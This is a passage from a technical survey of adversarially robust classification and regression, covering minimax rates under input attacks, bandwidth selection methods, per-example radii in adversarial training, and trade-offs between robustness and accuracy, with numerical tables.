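| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.183 |

The errors balance at h = r^(1/(β+1)), which is also the width of the most damaging stripes. The classifier smooths away alternations narrower than this and follows wider ones. When label noise is also taken into account, the best bandwidth is of order max(n^(−1/(2β+d)), r^(1/(β+1))).

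Regression needs less smoothing than classification. Peng and Yang show that when the learner predicts a number and the attacker can move the input by r, a suitable bandwidth is the larger of n^(−1/(2β+d)) and r. For β up to 1, moving an input by r changes the true function by at most order r^β. Averaging over a distance r adds an error of the same order, so a wider average has no benefit. In classification, a tiny change in the estimate of η can flip the label and cause a full error, so the average must be wide enough to remove unnecessary label changes. At r = 0.01 and β = 1, with plenty of data, the bandwidth should be about 0.1 for classification and 0.01 for regression.

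### When the attack term takes over

For one-dimensional inputs with β = 1 and α = 1/2, the minimax rate is n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4). Ignoring constants, it gives these values:

| Attack radius r | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.179 |

The two terms are equal at the transition radius, r = n^(−2/3), which is 0.01 for a thousand points and 0.0001 for a million. When r is well below this radius, more data reduces the error almost as fast as it would without an attacker, but when r is well above it, more data hardly helps. At r = 0.1, a thousand times as much data lowers the total only from 0.209 to 0.179.

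For any β and α with αβ < 1, the transition radius is of order n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), which is much larger in high dimensions. With ten dimensions and the same β and α as before, it is about 0.1 for a million points. The statistical term is then 0.18, so for most small attacks the shortage of data matters more than the attack.

Below the transition radius, the ordinary bandwidth n^(−1/(2β+d)) is wide enough, so a learner who knows that r is in this range doesn't need its exact value. Above the transition radius, the best bandwidth depends on r. Choosing the bandwidth for the largest plausible radius limits the damage at all smaller radii, but it sacrifices clean accuracy unnecessarily if the attacker is weak. The bandwidth also depends on β, which is usually unknown. A later section covers procedures that choose the bandwidth from the data.

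### When some directions are rougher than others

The probability of a label may vary abruptly with one feature and gradually with another. Suppose η has smoothness β₁ in the first direction, β₂ in the second, and so on. Zhang and colleagues show that the statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean of these values,

d / (1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d),

while the attack term depends only on the smallest. For two dimensions and α = 1, the terms are:

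| Smoothness in the two directions | Statistical term | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | n^(−0.33) | r^0.67 |
| 1/2 and 2 | n^(−0.44) | r^0.67 |
| 2 and 2 | n^(−0.67) | r |

If η is made smoother only in the second direction, learning speeds up because the classifier can average over a longer distance in that direction and use more labels. With a million training points, the statistical term falls from 0.01 to about 0.002. The attack term does not change, because the attacker can still move inputs in the rough direction, where the more likely label may change often. The worst-case distribution in the proof varies only in the rough direction.

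### Why earlier rates were faster

Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, found a much smaller attack term, r^(β(1+α)), for β up to 1. They studied two weaker kinds of change, neither of which depends on the fitted classifier or the true label. One moves each input a distance r in a random direction. The other moves an input with η above 1/2 to the point within distance r where η is lowest, and any other input to the point within that distance where η is highest.

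In the uniform example with the threshold at 1/2, the second attack flips the prediction for every input within r of the threshold but raises the error by only 2r², compared with r + r² under the worst-case attack. At r = 0.1, the increases are 0.02 and 0.11. Labels near the threshold are almost evenly mixed, so flipping the predictions corrects nearly as many errors as it causes. The worst-case attacker knows each true label, so it never corrects an error. Random changes raise the error by r². This agrees with a result of Xing and colleagues that their attack differs from random noise only by a constant factor once the change is large enough to matter.

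The same reasoning explains their rate. An attack can flip the Bayes classifier's prediction only if the original input lies within r of the boundary, where η is within order r^β of 1/2. The share of inputs this close is at most order r^(αβ), and each flip adds at most order r^β to the probability of error at that input. A worst-case attacker can also exploit small mistakes in the fitted boundary, which an attack chosen in advance would usually miss.

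Regression under attack is also easier than classification. Peng and Yang's rate for squared error is n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + r^(2β) when β is at most 1, and the second term becomes r² when β is larger. The table compares the three problems for d = 1, β = 1 and, in classification, α = 1/2.

| Problem | Attack term | Transition radius, n = 1,000 | Transition radius, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, worst-case attack | r^0.75 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
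| Classification, attacks fixed in advance | r^1.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Regression, worst-case attack | r² | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Suppose the aim in regression is to limit the error at the worst input instead of the average error. The best prediction under attack is then halfway between the largest and smallest values that the true function takes within the attacker's reach, as Peng and Yang (2025) show in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*. Classification has no such local rule, because the best robust classifier cannot choose each input's label separately.

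Smoothing still matters in regression. Without an attacker, an estimator can fit every noisy training value exactly and still achieve the minimax rate, for example by following a smooth curve with a narrow spike at each training point. An attacker can move inputs onto the spikes. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that any estimator that fits the data exactly has an additional error determined by the largest noise value within the attacker's reach. More data can increase this error. If the noise is Gaussian and r = 0.01, a typical input on the interval from 0 to 1 has about 20 of 1,000 training points within reach, and the largest squared noise value among them is on average about 5 times the noise variance. With a million training points, 20,000 are within reach, and the average rises to about 17 times the variance.

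### Assumptions that real data may break

The rate for classification holds under the assumption that inputs fill a d-dimensional cube, with a density that is neither close to zero nor very large anywhere. Many kinds of data don't fit this assumption. In images, for example, most combinations of pixel values never occur. Audibert and Tsybakov show that if the density can approach zero, the best rate for clean error slows to n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)). For d = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/2, this rate is 0.0027 at a million points, instead of 0.001.

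Gaps in the data can also make the problem easier, since an attack need not increase the error if the classes are more than 2r apart. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that the excess clean error can fall exponentially in n when η stays a fixed distance away from 1/2. If η is also continuous and takes values on both sides of 1/2, the inputs must leave a gap. The worst-case rate for inputs that fill a cube can be far too pessimistic for such data.

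Excess robust error can be small even when η is not smooth. In the earlier example where inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1, η jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at zero. This jump violates the smoothness condition for every positive β, but the Bayes classifier still has only one boundary point. Its excess robust error is 0.75r, lower than the r + r² in the smooth uniform example. The smoothness and margin conditions guarantee that some accurate classifier has a short boundary, but they are not necessary for one to exist.

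A finite sample cannot confirm that η satisfies the conditions for a given α and β, since η could oscillate between the training points. The rates also leave out constant factors, which may be large and may grow with the number of dimensions, so they do not predict the error on a particular dataset.

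## Procedures that set their own smoothing or radius

The bandwidth that gives the best rate depends on the attack radius r and on the smoothness β of the regression function η, and a learner usually knows neither. The learner can use a held-out sample to compensate for not knowing β. In regression, a different method also works when r is unknown. Methods for training neural networks can set a separate radius for each example, but they have much less theory behind them, and the user still has to choose other settings that limit those radii.

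### Choosing a bandwidth on held-out data

ALPHA, the classifier that Zhang and colleagues propose, estimates η with local polynomials and chooses their bandwidths as follows:

1. Set aside about n/log n of the n training points at random.
2. For each input feature, list the bandwidths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Leave out those below r, and any combination whose cells would be too small to hold one training point on average.
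3. For each remaining combination, divide the space into cells of that size, fit a polynomial to the labels in each cell, and predict +1 wherever the polynomial is at least 1/2.
4. Count the robust errors at r on the held-out points and keep the classifier with the fewest.
5. Repeat with other random splits and take a majority vote of the chosen classifiers.

With 1,000 training points, ALPHA holds out 145. At r = 0.08, the possible bandwidths for each feature are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The vote matters because a single split can favour a poor bandwidth by chance.

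With N candidates and m held-out points, the expected excess robust error for a single split is at most

2 · (expected excess of the best candidate) + C · (log(2N)/m)^((1+α)/(2+α)),

where α is the margin exponent and C is a constant. Whatever β and α are, the list contains bandwidths close to the best ones, so the first term shrinks at the minimax rate. The second term is the price of having to choose. It shrinks faster than the statistical part of the minimax rate whenever αβ is less than the number of dimensions d. For d = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/2, it is roughly n^(−0.6), compared with n^(−0.5). ALPHA therefore attains the minimax rate without knowing β or α, although the user must choose a polynomial degree high enough for the smoothness of η.

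The added error is this small because of the margin condition. Under this condition, a classifier with a small excess robust error makes the same errors as the Bayes classifier on nearly all inputs. Their errors therefore differ at few held-out points, so even a small held-out sample is enough to estimate the average difference precisely.

ALPHA still needs r to count robust errors in step 4. One could repeat that step for every r, but would not know which of the resulting classifiers to use.

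Even with the right r, ALPHA need not converge to the r-optimal classifier. In the uniform example, where η(x) = x, only the bandwidths 1 and 1/2 remain at r = 0.3. With either bandwidth, the polynomials approach η as the sample grows, so the boundary approaches 1/2 and the robust error approaches 0.64. A constant classifier would have a robust error of 0.50, but ALPHA's list doesn't include one. The guarantee still holds because it allows a constant factor and measures the excess over the Bayes error. Adding the two constant classifiers to the list would solve the problem here, since the bound for held-out selection applies to any finite list of classifiers.

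### Simulations and a test on breast-cancer data

Zhang and colleagues ran ALPHA with 11 splits at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08, and averaged each simulation over 100 repetitions. One simulation compared choosing the bandwidth by robust error with choosing it by clean error. It used 400 points on a line and a function η that stays within 0.01 of 1/2 for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, so mislabelling this whole strip adds only 0.0013 to the clean error. Selection by clean error therefore does little to prevent stray label changes there, but at r = 0.04 each one can expose up to 8% of inputs to attack. As r grew, the share of exposed inputs rose sharply under clean selection. It stayed much lower under robust selection, which raised the clean error only modestly.

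Another simulation used an η that is rough in one direction and changes linearly in the other. At small radii, separate bandwidths for the two directions gave a noticeably lower robust error than a common bandwidth, but the advantage shrank as r grew.

On a similar function, with 200 to 600 training points, ALPHA had a lower robust error than four other methods at small and moderate radii, and was competitive with them at larger ones. Two were nearest-neighbour methods, adversarial pruning and the robust 1-nearest-neighbour rule, and the other two, PGD training and TRADES, train neural networks. PGD training is standard adversarial training with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. TRADES adds to the clean loss a penalty for predictions that change within r. The test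 function suits ALPHA, whose separate bandwidths are designed for functions of this kind.

The test on real data used three measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 breast tumours, 357 benign and 212 malignant. Zhang and colleagues replaced each measurement by its rank in the training sample, scaled from 0 to 1, so changing one measurement by 0.08 moves a tumour past about 8% of the training tumours. They trained all five methods at r = 0.08 on 80% of the tumours, tested them on the rest at the same 17 radii, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

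| Method | Mean test error over 17 radii | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| PGD training | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| TRADES | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
| Adversarial pruning with nearest neighbours | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
| Robust 1-nearest neighbour | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

ALPHA's lead over PGD training amounts to half a case in a test set of 114. The lead came from the larger radii, and at small radii ALPHA, PGD training and TRADES performed similarly. The standard errors measure variation between splits of the same 569 cases, so they provide little evidence of how the methods would rank on new patients.

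Sixteen of the 17 test radii are smaller than the training radius, so the experiment mostly tests what happens when the learner overestimates the attacker. All five methods remained far more accurate than always predicting "benign", which is wrong on 37% of cases, so preparing for the largest expected attack did not ruin accuracy on these data. But Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the methods at the smaller radii, so we cannot tell how much accuracy was lost by overestimating. They also did not test attacks above 0.08, where the training radius would have been too small.

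### Lepski's method in regression

The regression estimator Peng and Yang proposed in 2025 needs neither β nor r. It also uses local polynomials, but it chooses a separate bandwidth at each position, using a method Oleg Lepski introduced in 1991.

The learner can work out the likely size of the noise in an estimate from the number of points in the window, but it cannot directly observe the distortion caused by changes in the true function within the window. Lepski's method detects this distortion by comparing estimates made with different bandwidths (window widths). If the estimates from a wide window and a narrow one differ by more than noise can explain, the wide one must be distorted. The method therefore uses the largest bandwidth whose estimate agrees, within the noise, with the estimates from all smaller bandwidths.

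Suppose the true function is 0 up to 1/2 and 1 beyond it. There are 10,000 training points spread evenly from 0 to 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the method tolerates a difference of three standard errors. At 0.4, the points within 0.1 have an average close to 0, with a standard error of 0.022. A quarter of the points within 0.2 lie beyond 1/2, so their average is about 0.25. The difference is far more than three standard errors (0.067), so the method chooses 0.1. At 0.47, too many of the points within 0.05 lie beyond 1/2, and the method usually chooses 0.025.

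In Peng and Yang's version, the tolerance at bandwidth h is C√(log n/(nhᵈ)). The factor √log n makes the comparisons reliable at all positions and bandwidths at once. This is also why the estimator does not need r. If f is the true function, f̂ the estimate, and the attacker moves x to x′, then

|f̂(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)|.

The first term on the right is the estimation error at x′. It is small at every position, so it stays small however far the attacker can move the input. The second term does not depend on the estimator.

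The price is a logarithmic factor. For β up to 1, the squared error is of order

r^(2β) + (log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)),

whereas a learner who knows β and r can achieve the same rate without log n. For d = 1 and β = 1, the factor multiplies the second term by 3.6 at a thousand training points and by 5.8 at a million, ignoring constants. It hardly matters once the attack term dominates. With a million points and r = 0.1, the sum rises only from 0.0101 to 0.0106. A learner who knows r can avoid the logarithm by averaging over a distance of at least r, so that the attacker cannot choose among many separately noisy estimates. Peng and Yang leave open whether a learner without r must pay this price. If the goal is to limit the error at the worst input instead of the average error, there is no extra price, because the best possible rate already contains the logarithm.

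The user still has to supply the constant C and an upper limit on the smoothness. The theorem requires only that C be "sufficiently large", and the paper has no experiments that would help in choosing a practical value.

### Why classification still needs the radius

Small changes in η can flip labels, and whether the classifier should follow them depends on the attack radius r. Estimating η with Lepski's method and predicting +1 wherever the estimate is at least 1/2 does not take r into account.

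Suppose η is slightly below 1/2 along a line, except for a bump of width 0.001 where it rises just above 1/2. If η changes by at most 0.01 over a distance of 0.01, the bump can be at most 0.0005 high. A regression estimate that includes the bump is harmless, since moving an input onto it changes the prediction by at most 0.0005. A classifier that includes the bump gives it the opposite label, so an attacker with r = 0.01 can change the predicted label of about 2% of evenly spread inputs. Ignoring the bump would add less than a millionth to the clean error. With no attacker, including the bump is still better, so deciding whether to include it requires knowing r.

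Zhang and colleagues proved that this can affect the rate as well. When β is at most 1 and αβ is below 1, a classifier that attains the best rate for clean error on all distributions in the class cannot also attain the best rate for robust error at radii far above the transition radius, where the attack term dominates. A learner that does not know r returns the same classifier whatever r is, so it cannot attain the best rate at every radius, even if it can choose any bandwidth.

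### Neural networks with a radius for each example

Adversarial training of neural networks usually uses the same radius for every example. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard radius is 8/255 under the maximum norm, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. From 2018 onwards, several groups replaced the single radius with one that depends on the example.

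*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets the radius for each example to its margin, the distance from the example to the network's current boundary. For each correctly classified example, the algorithm runs a PGD attack, then searches along its direction for the point where the prediction changes. Training lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away. The algorithm trains normally on misclassified examples and stops pushing the boundary away from examples whose margin exceeds a cap, d_max.

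The cap still has to come from the user, and it can determine where the boundary ends up. Suppose half the inputs are at −3 with negative labels and half are at 3 with positive labels. For a threshold t between them, the margins are 3 + t and 3 − t, which always add up to 6. Maximizing the average margin therefore gives no reason to prefer 0 to 2.9. The objective that Ding and colleagues use adds up the amounts by which margins fall short of d_max, and the best thresholds depend on the cap:

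| Cap d_max | Thresholds that minimize the objective |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 only |
| 4 | −1 to 1 |
| 6 or more | −3 to 3 |

The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier is the unique solution only when the cap is 3, half the distance between the classes. A support vector machine would find the same threshold without a cap, because it maximizes the smallest margin.

On CIFAR-10, performance was much less sensitive to the cap than to a fixed radius. The table gives percent accuracy under the strongest of many PGD attacks, some transferred from other networks.

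| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Margins, cap 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Margins, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

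Training at a fixed radius of 24/255 did no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Margin training with a cap of 32/255 kept most of its clean accuracy. The fixed-radius failure was partly an optimization problem. When Ding and colleagues raised the radius gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs (passes through the training data), clean accuracy was 58.4% and accuracy at 8/255 was 41.1%.

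A comparison with TRADES weakens the evidence for individual radii, because changing the loss function helped more than giving each example its own radius. TRADES uses the same radius for every example, but at attack radii up to 12/255 it was more accurate than margin training with the 32/255 cap. Its average accuracy over clean inputs and eight attack radii was also higher, at 30.5% against 29.4%.

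*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) uses a simpler rule. After a warm-up at a common radius, the algorithm attacks each example at slightly more than its current radius. If the attack fails, the algorithm raises the radius by a small step. If it succeeds, the algorithm attacks again at the current radius, and lowers the radius by a step if that attack also succeeds. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered its accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 from 42.4% to 41.2%.

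The loss of accuracy was clearer on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table compares the method with training at a fixed radius of 16/255, using a 50-layer network and attacks that target a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| Radius for each example | 62.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 22.7 |

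Individual radii raised accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points without an attack but lowered it by 13 points at an attack strength of 16/255. Which network is better depends on whether the attack can be much stronger than 8/255. The same trade-off arose with the local regions V_x.

Customized adversarial training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) adjusts each example's label as well as its radius. Every radius starts at zero and rises by a step whenever an attack at the larger radius fails, up to a fixed maximum. Examples with larger radii get less certain target labels, on the grounds that a network should not be fully confident about an input that an attack has pushed close to the boundary.

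One of their preliminary experiments measured the effect of overestimating the radius. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 at fixed radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and tested all three versions at 0.01. Each version classified more than 99% of the training images correctly under attack, so the network could satisfy even the larger radii on the training set, but accuracy on new images fell from 69.8% to 69.1% and then to 66.0% as the training radius increased.

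Cheng and colleagues' full method had a clean accuracy of 93.5% on CIFAR-10. Under PGD at 8/255 its accuracy was 73%, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison. A stronger attack might lower the 73% considerably, because PGD relies on the slope of the loss and softened labels can flatten it. Cheng and colleagues note that networks trained this way tend to resist PGD better than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. They adjusted their own loss to compensate, and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 71%.

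No consistency theorem covers any of these three methods. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable training step at the nearest successful attack on a training example increases that example's margin. But finding the nearest attack on a neural network is generally intractable, and increasing one margin can reduce another, as in the example with two inputs. The theorem in *CAT* uses the sizes of a network's margins to bound its clean error when it fits its training data. Neither result implies that the network approaches the r-optimal classifier or the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier as the sample grows.

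Noisy labels are also a problem, as they are for the distances Chowdhury and Urner estimate from a sample. If a large network fits even the wrong labels, its boundary passes close to many correctly labelled examples, and their radii shrink towards zero.

### Several radii in one network

Another approach trains a single network on attacks of many sizes. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, tested this on video clips of 101 human actions. In one version, the algorithm draws the radius at random from the even numbers from 0 to 12, favouring those at which the current network has a high loss. In another, the radius rises or falls steadily during training. The table gives accuracy in percent, with radii in units of 1/255 of the pixel brightness range.

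| Training radius | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| Fixed at 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Fixed at 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Random, 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The rising schedule was better than every fixed radius at all four attack levels, including 15, which it never used in training. The falling schedule was the least robust of all, although it used the same range of radii. The order of the attacks during training therefore matters, and statistical theory about the best classifier for each r does not cover this effect. The results are also sensitive to other settings. With the radius fixed at 8, changing only the step size of the training attack moved clean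 accuracy between 29% and 73%.

A network can also leave part of the decision until after training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, minimized

(1 − λ) · clean loss + λ · loss under attack,

with a new random λ for each training example. The network receives λ as an additional input, which rescales its internal signals, so the user can change λ at any time without retraining. A first version behaved almost the same at every λ, because clean and attacked images produce different internal statistics. Separate normalization layers for the two kinds of image solved this. On photographs of house numbers, one network could move between 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy at one end and 97.1% and 37.3% at the other.

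The setting λ is a weight, and the training radius stayed at 8/255. An operator who learns that attacks have become more likely can raise λ, but that does not prepare the network for attacks larger than 8/255. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) also notes that networks that take λ as an extra input need more computation and storage and often respond more slowly.

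### Successors and tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still varies the radius during training, often to reduce computation or make training more stable. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the examples by the network's confidence and sets each example's radius by its rank, instead of using the usual 8/255. Like customized training, it softens the labels, by an amount that depends on the network's current accuracy.

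Large radii remain difficult for fast methods, which save time by computing each training attack in very few steps. These methods can suddenly lose their robustness to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) compares four fast methods on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, their accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was between 42% and 49%. At 16/255, it was 29% and 27% for two of them, but 9% and 0% for the others. The paper's own method, one of the two more accurate ones at 16/255, adapts the step size of the attack, but someone must still choose the radius.

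*Epsilon-scheduling*, which varies the radius during training, also helps when a network already trained on ordinary images has to learn a new task robustly. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that a larger radius makes the network start learning the new task later. The schedule itself has two timing settings. The paper repeated a few of its tests with AutoAttack, a stronger and more varied set of attacks, and got similar results, so it is less likely to give a false impression of robustness than studies that used only PGD.

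After training, a user can also change how much computation a model uses at prediction time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about images, at radii of 16/255 and 64/255. Extra computation made a model more robust if its training had included attacks from the start, but helped little if its image component had received only light robust training. Attacks on language models usually have no radius. For these models, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made many attacks less successful, but *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning steps.

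## When robustness costs accuracy, and how much

Robustness reduces accuracy when the classifier with the lowest robust error has a higher clean error than the lowest achievable. In the uniform example, where inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the classifier with the lowest robust error at r = 0.3 is constant. Its clean error is 0.50, while the lowest achievable is 0.25. This conflict comes from the distribution, so neither more data nor a richer class of classifiers would remove it. A conflict can also arise because the learner is restricted to simple classifiers or has too little data to find one that is both accurate and robust.

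### Accurate but fragile features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones. The two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common. The first feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d features equals 3/√d for positive inputs and −3/√d for negative ones, plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

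With d = 10,000, the means of the weak features are only 0.03 and −0.03, so a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label with probability 0.999. An attacker limited to r in the maximum norm can shift every weak feature by r, which shifts their average by r. The table gives the robust errors of two simple classifiers.

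| Attack radius r | Sign of the weak features' average | Sign of the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.159 | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

The average is the better choice up to r ≈ 0.014, and the first feature is better for larger r below 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if r is at least 0.06 in this example, any classifier with a clean error of δ has an astuteness of at most 19δ. Astuteness is therefore at most 19% when the clean error is 1%, and at most 76% when it is 4%.

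This is because an attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class and leave the first feature alone. A positive input with a correct first feature then looks exactly like an unaltered negative input with a wrong one. The first feature is wrong in 5% of inputs, so a classifier with a clean error of 1% mislabels at most a fifth of those inputs. It therefore correctly labels at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose first feature is correct. These make up 95% of all inputs, so its astuteness is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Astuteness is even lower if the classifier makes some of its clean errors on inputs with a correct first feature.

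The training method determines which features a classifier uses. When the weak features are slightly stronger (4/√d) and data is unlimited, a soft-margin support vector machine trained on clean inputs has a clean accuracy above 99% and an astuteness below 1%. Training it to minimize the worst-case loss instead makes both 95%.

### Unequal classes and unequal spreads

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the exact optimum for two Gaussian classes with equal spread. In one dimension, suppose the means are 1 and −1, the standard deviations are 1, and a share π of inputs is positive. For r below 1, the best robust classifier predicts +1 above the threshold

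log((1 − π)/π) / (2(1 − r)).

When the classes are equally common, the threshold is 0 at every such r, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. When 20% of inputs are positive, the threshold rises from 0.69 at r = 0 to 1.39 at r = 0.5. An attack affects a threshold classifier as if each mean had moved a distance r towards the other. An input's position is then weaker evidence of its label, so the classifier should rely more on which class is more common.

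| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.69 (Bayes) | 0.112 | 0.208 |
| Threshold at 1.39 (best robust) | 0.137 | 0.186 |
| Always negative | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse here than always predicting the negative label. Raising the threshold to 1.39 reduces robust error by 2.2 percentage points but increases clean error by 2.5 points.

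More complicated classifiers cannot avoid this trade-off, even in many dimensions. Among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded to include every point within distance r of it. Dobriban and colleagues use this fact to replace the positive and negative regions of any classifier with half-spaces, which produces a linear classifier without increasing either error. With three classes, the best robust classifier may never predict the middle class.

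Robustness and accuracy can conflict even when the classes are equally common, if some features vary more than others. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the optimal robust classifier for this case and credits earlier work with closely related results. When the features are independent, the Bayes classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. The robust classifier adds a constant to every variance, and this constant grows with r.

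Suppose one feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The second is more informative, but an attacker with r = 0.5 under the Euclidean norm can reverse its sign.

| Weights on the two features | Clean error | Robust error at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 (Bayes) | 0.013 | 0.988 |
| 1 and 0.43 (best robust) | 0.139 | 0.294 |

Structure in the inputs can ease the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, show that when a few hidden variables determine many observed features, a classifier can be nearly optimal for both standard and robust error. For example, suppose the single feature in the example with 20% positive inputs appears as 100 identical copies. Moving all of them by t takes a Euclidean distance of 10t, so an attacker with r = 0.5 can move their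 average by only 0.05. The best robust threshold is then 0.73, close to the Bayes threshold of 0.69. Under the maximum norm, the copies would not help, because the attacker could move every copy by 0.5.

### Matching the radius to the distribution

Chowdhury and Urner's margin rate Φ(r) is the share of inputs that lie within r of a point the Bayes classifier labels differently. It also bounds how much accuracy can be lost by using the r-optimal classifier instead of the Bayes classifier. The r-optimal classifier's clean error is at most its robust error, which is at most the Bayes classifier's robust error, and that is at most the Bayes error plus Φ(r).

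Someone willing to lose one percentage point of accuracy can therefore choose any r with Φ(r) ≤ 0.01. The Bayes classifier and the r-optimal classifier then each have clean and robust errors within 0.01 of the lowest possible. In the uniform example, Φ(r) = 2r, so r can be as large as 0.005.

If the labels have no noise, the two classifiers also disagree on at most a share Φ(r) of inputs. With noisy labels, they can disagree on more than that share even when their errors are similar. In the earlier example where η is 0.51 for inputs above 1/2 and 0.49 for inputs below it, Φ(r) is 0.02 at r = 0.01. At that radius, a constant classifier has a slightly lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. The two disagree on half of all inputs, although their clean errors differ by only 0.01.

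Choosing a radius slightly above the matched range can greatly reduce accuracy even without label noise. Chowdhury and Urner's proof uses two equally likely inputs with opposite labels. If the inputs are at 0 and 1, a threshold at 1/2 has zero robust error for any r below 0.5. At r = 0.51, no classifier can be robustly correct on both inputs, so the lowest possible robust error is 1/2. A constant classifier achieves this minimum, but its clean error is also 1/2.

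Chowdhury and Urner state that the optimal classifiers disagree on half the inputs at every radius above the matched range, but in this example that is certain only when r exceeds 1. At r = 0.51, a threshold at 0.52 protects the input at 0 and still labels both unaltered inputs correctly. Its robust error is 1/2, the same as a constant classifier's, but its clean error is zero. Minimising robust error alone doesn't favour this threshold over a constant, so it makes sense to break ties by choosing the classifier with lower clean error.

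Tie-breaking does not help in the uniform example. As r passes 0.207, the clean error of the best robust classifier jumps by 0.25, but the lowest possible robust error changes only gradually. A small overestimate of r can therefore make the classifier get another quarter of clean inputs wrong while barely improving its accuracy under attack.

### When simple classifiers cause the conflict

For a particular classification problem, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proved that every linear classifier satisfies

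robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some γ > 0. As the clean error goes to zero, the robust error must therefore approach 1. If γ were 1/2, for example, a clean error of 1% would imply a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran attributed this conflict to the limits of simple classifiers, not to robustness itself.

Restricting the class of classifiers can create a conflict between robustness and accuracy. For example, suppose three points in the plane are equally likely, with (0, 0) and (4, 0) labeled negative and (2, 0.2) labeled positive, and the attack radius is r = 0.5 under the Euclidean norm.

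| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Any line that labels all three points correctly | 0 | 1 |
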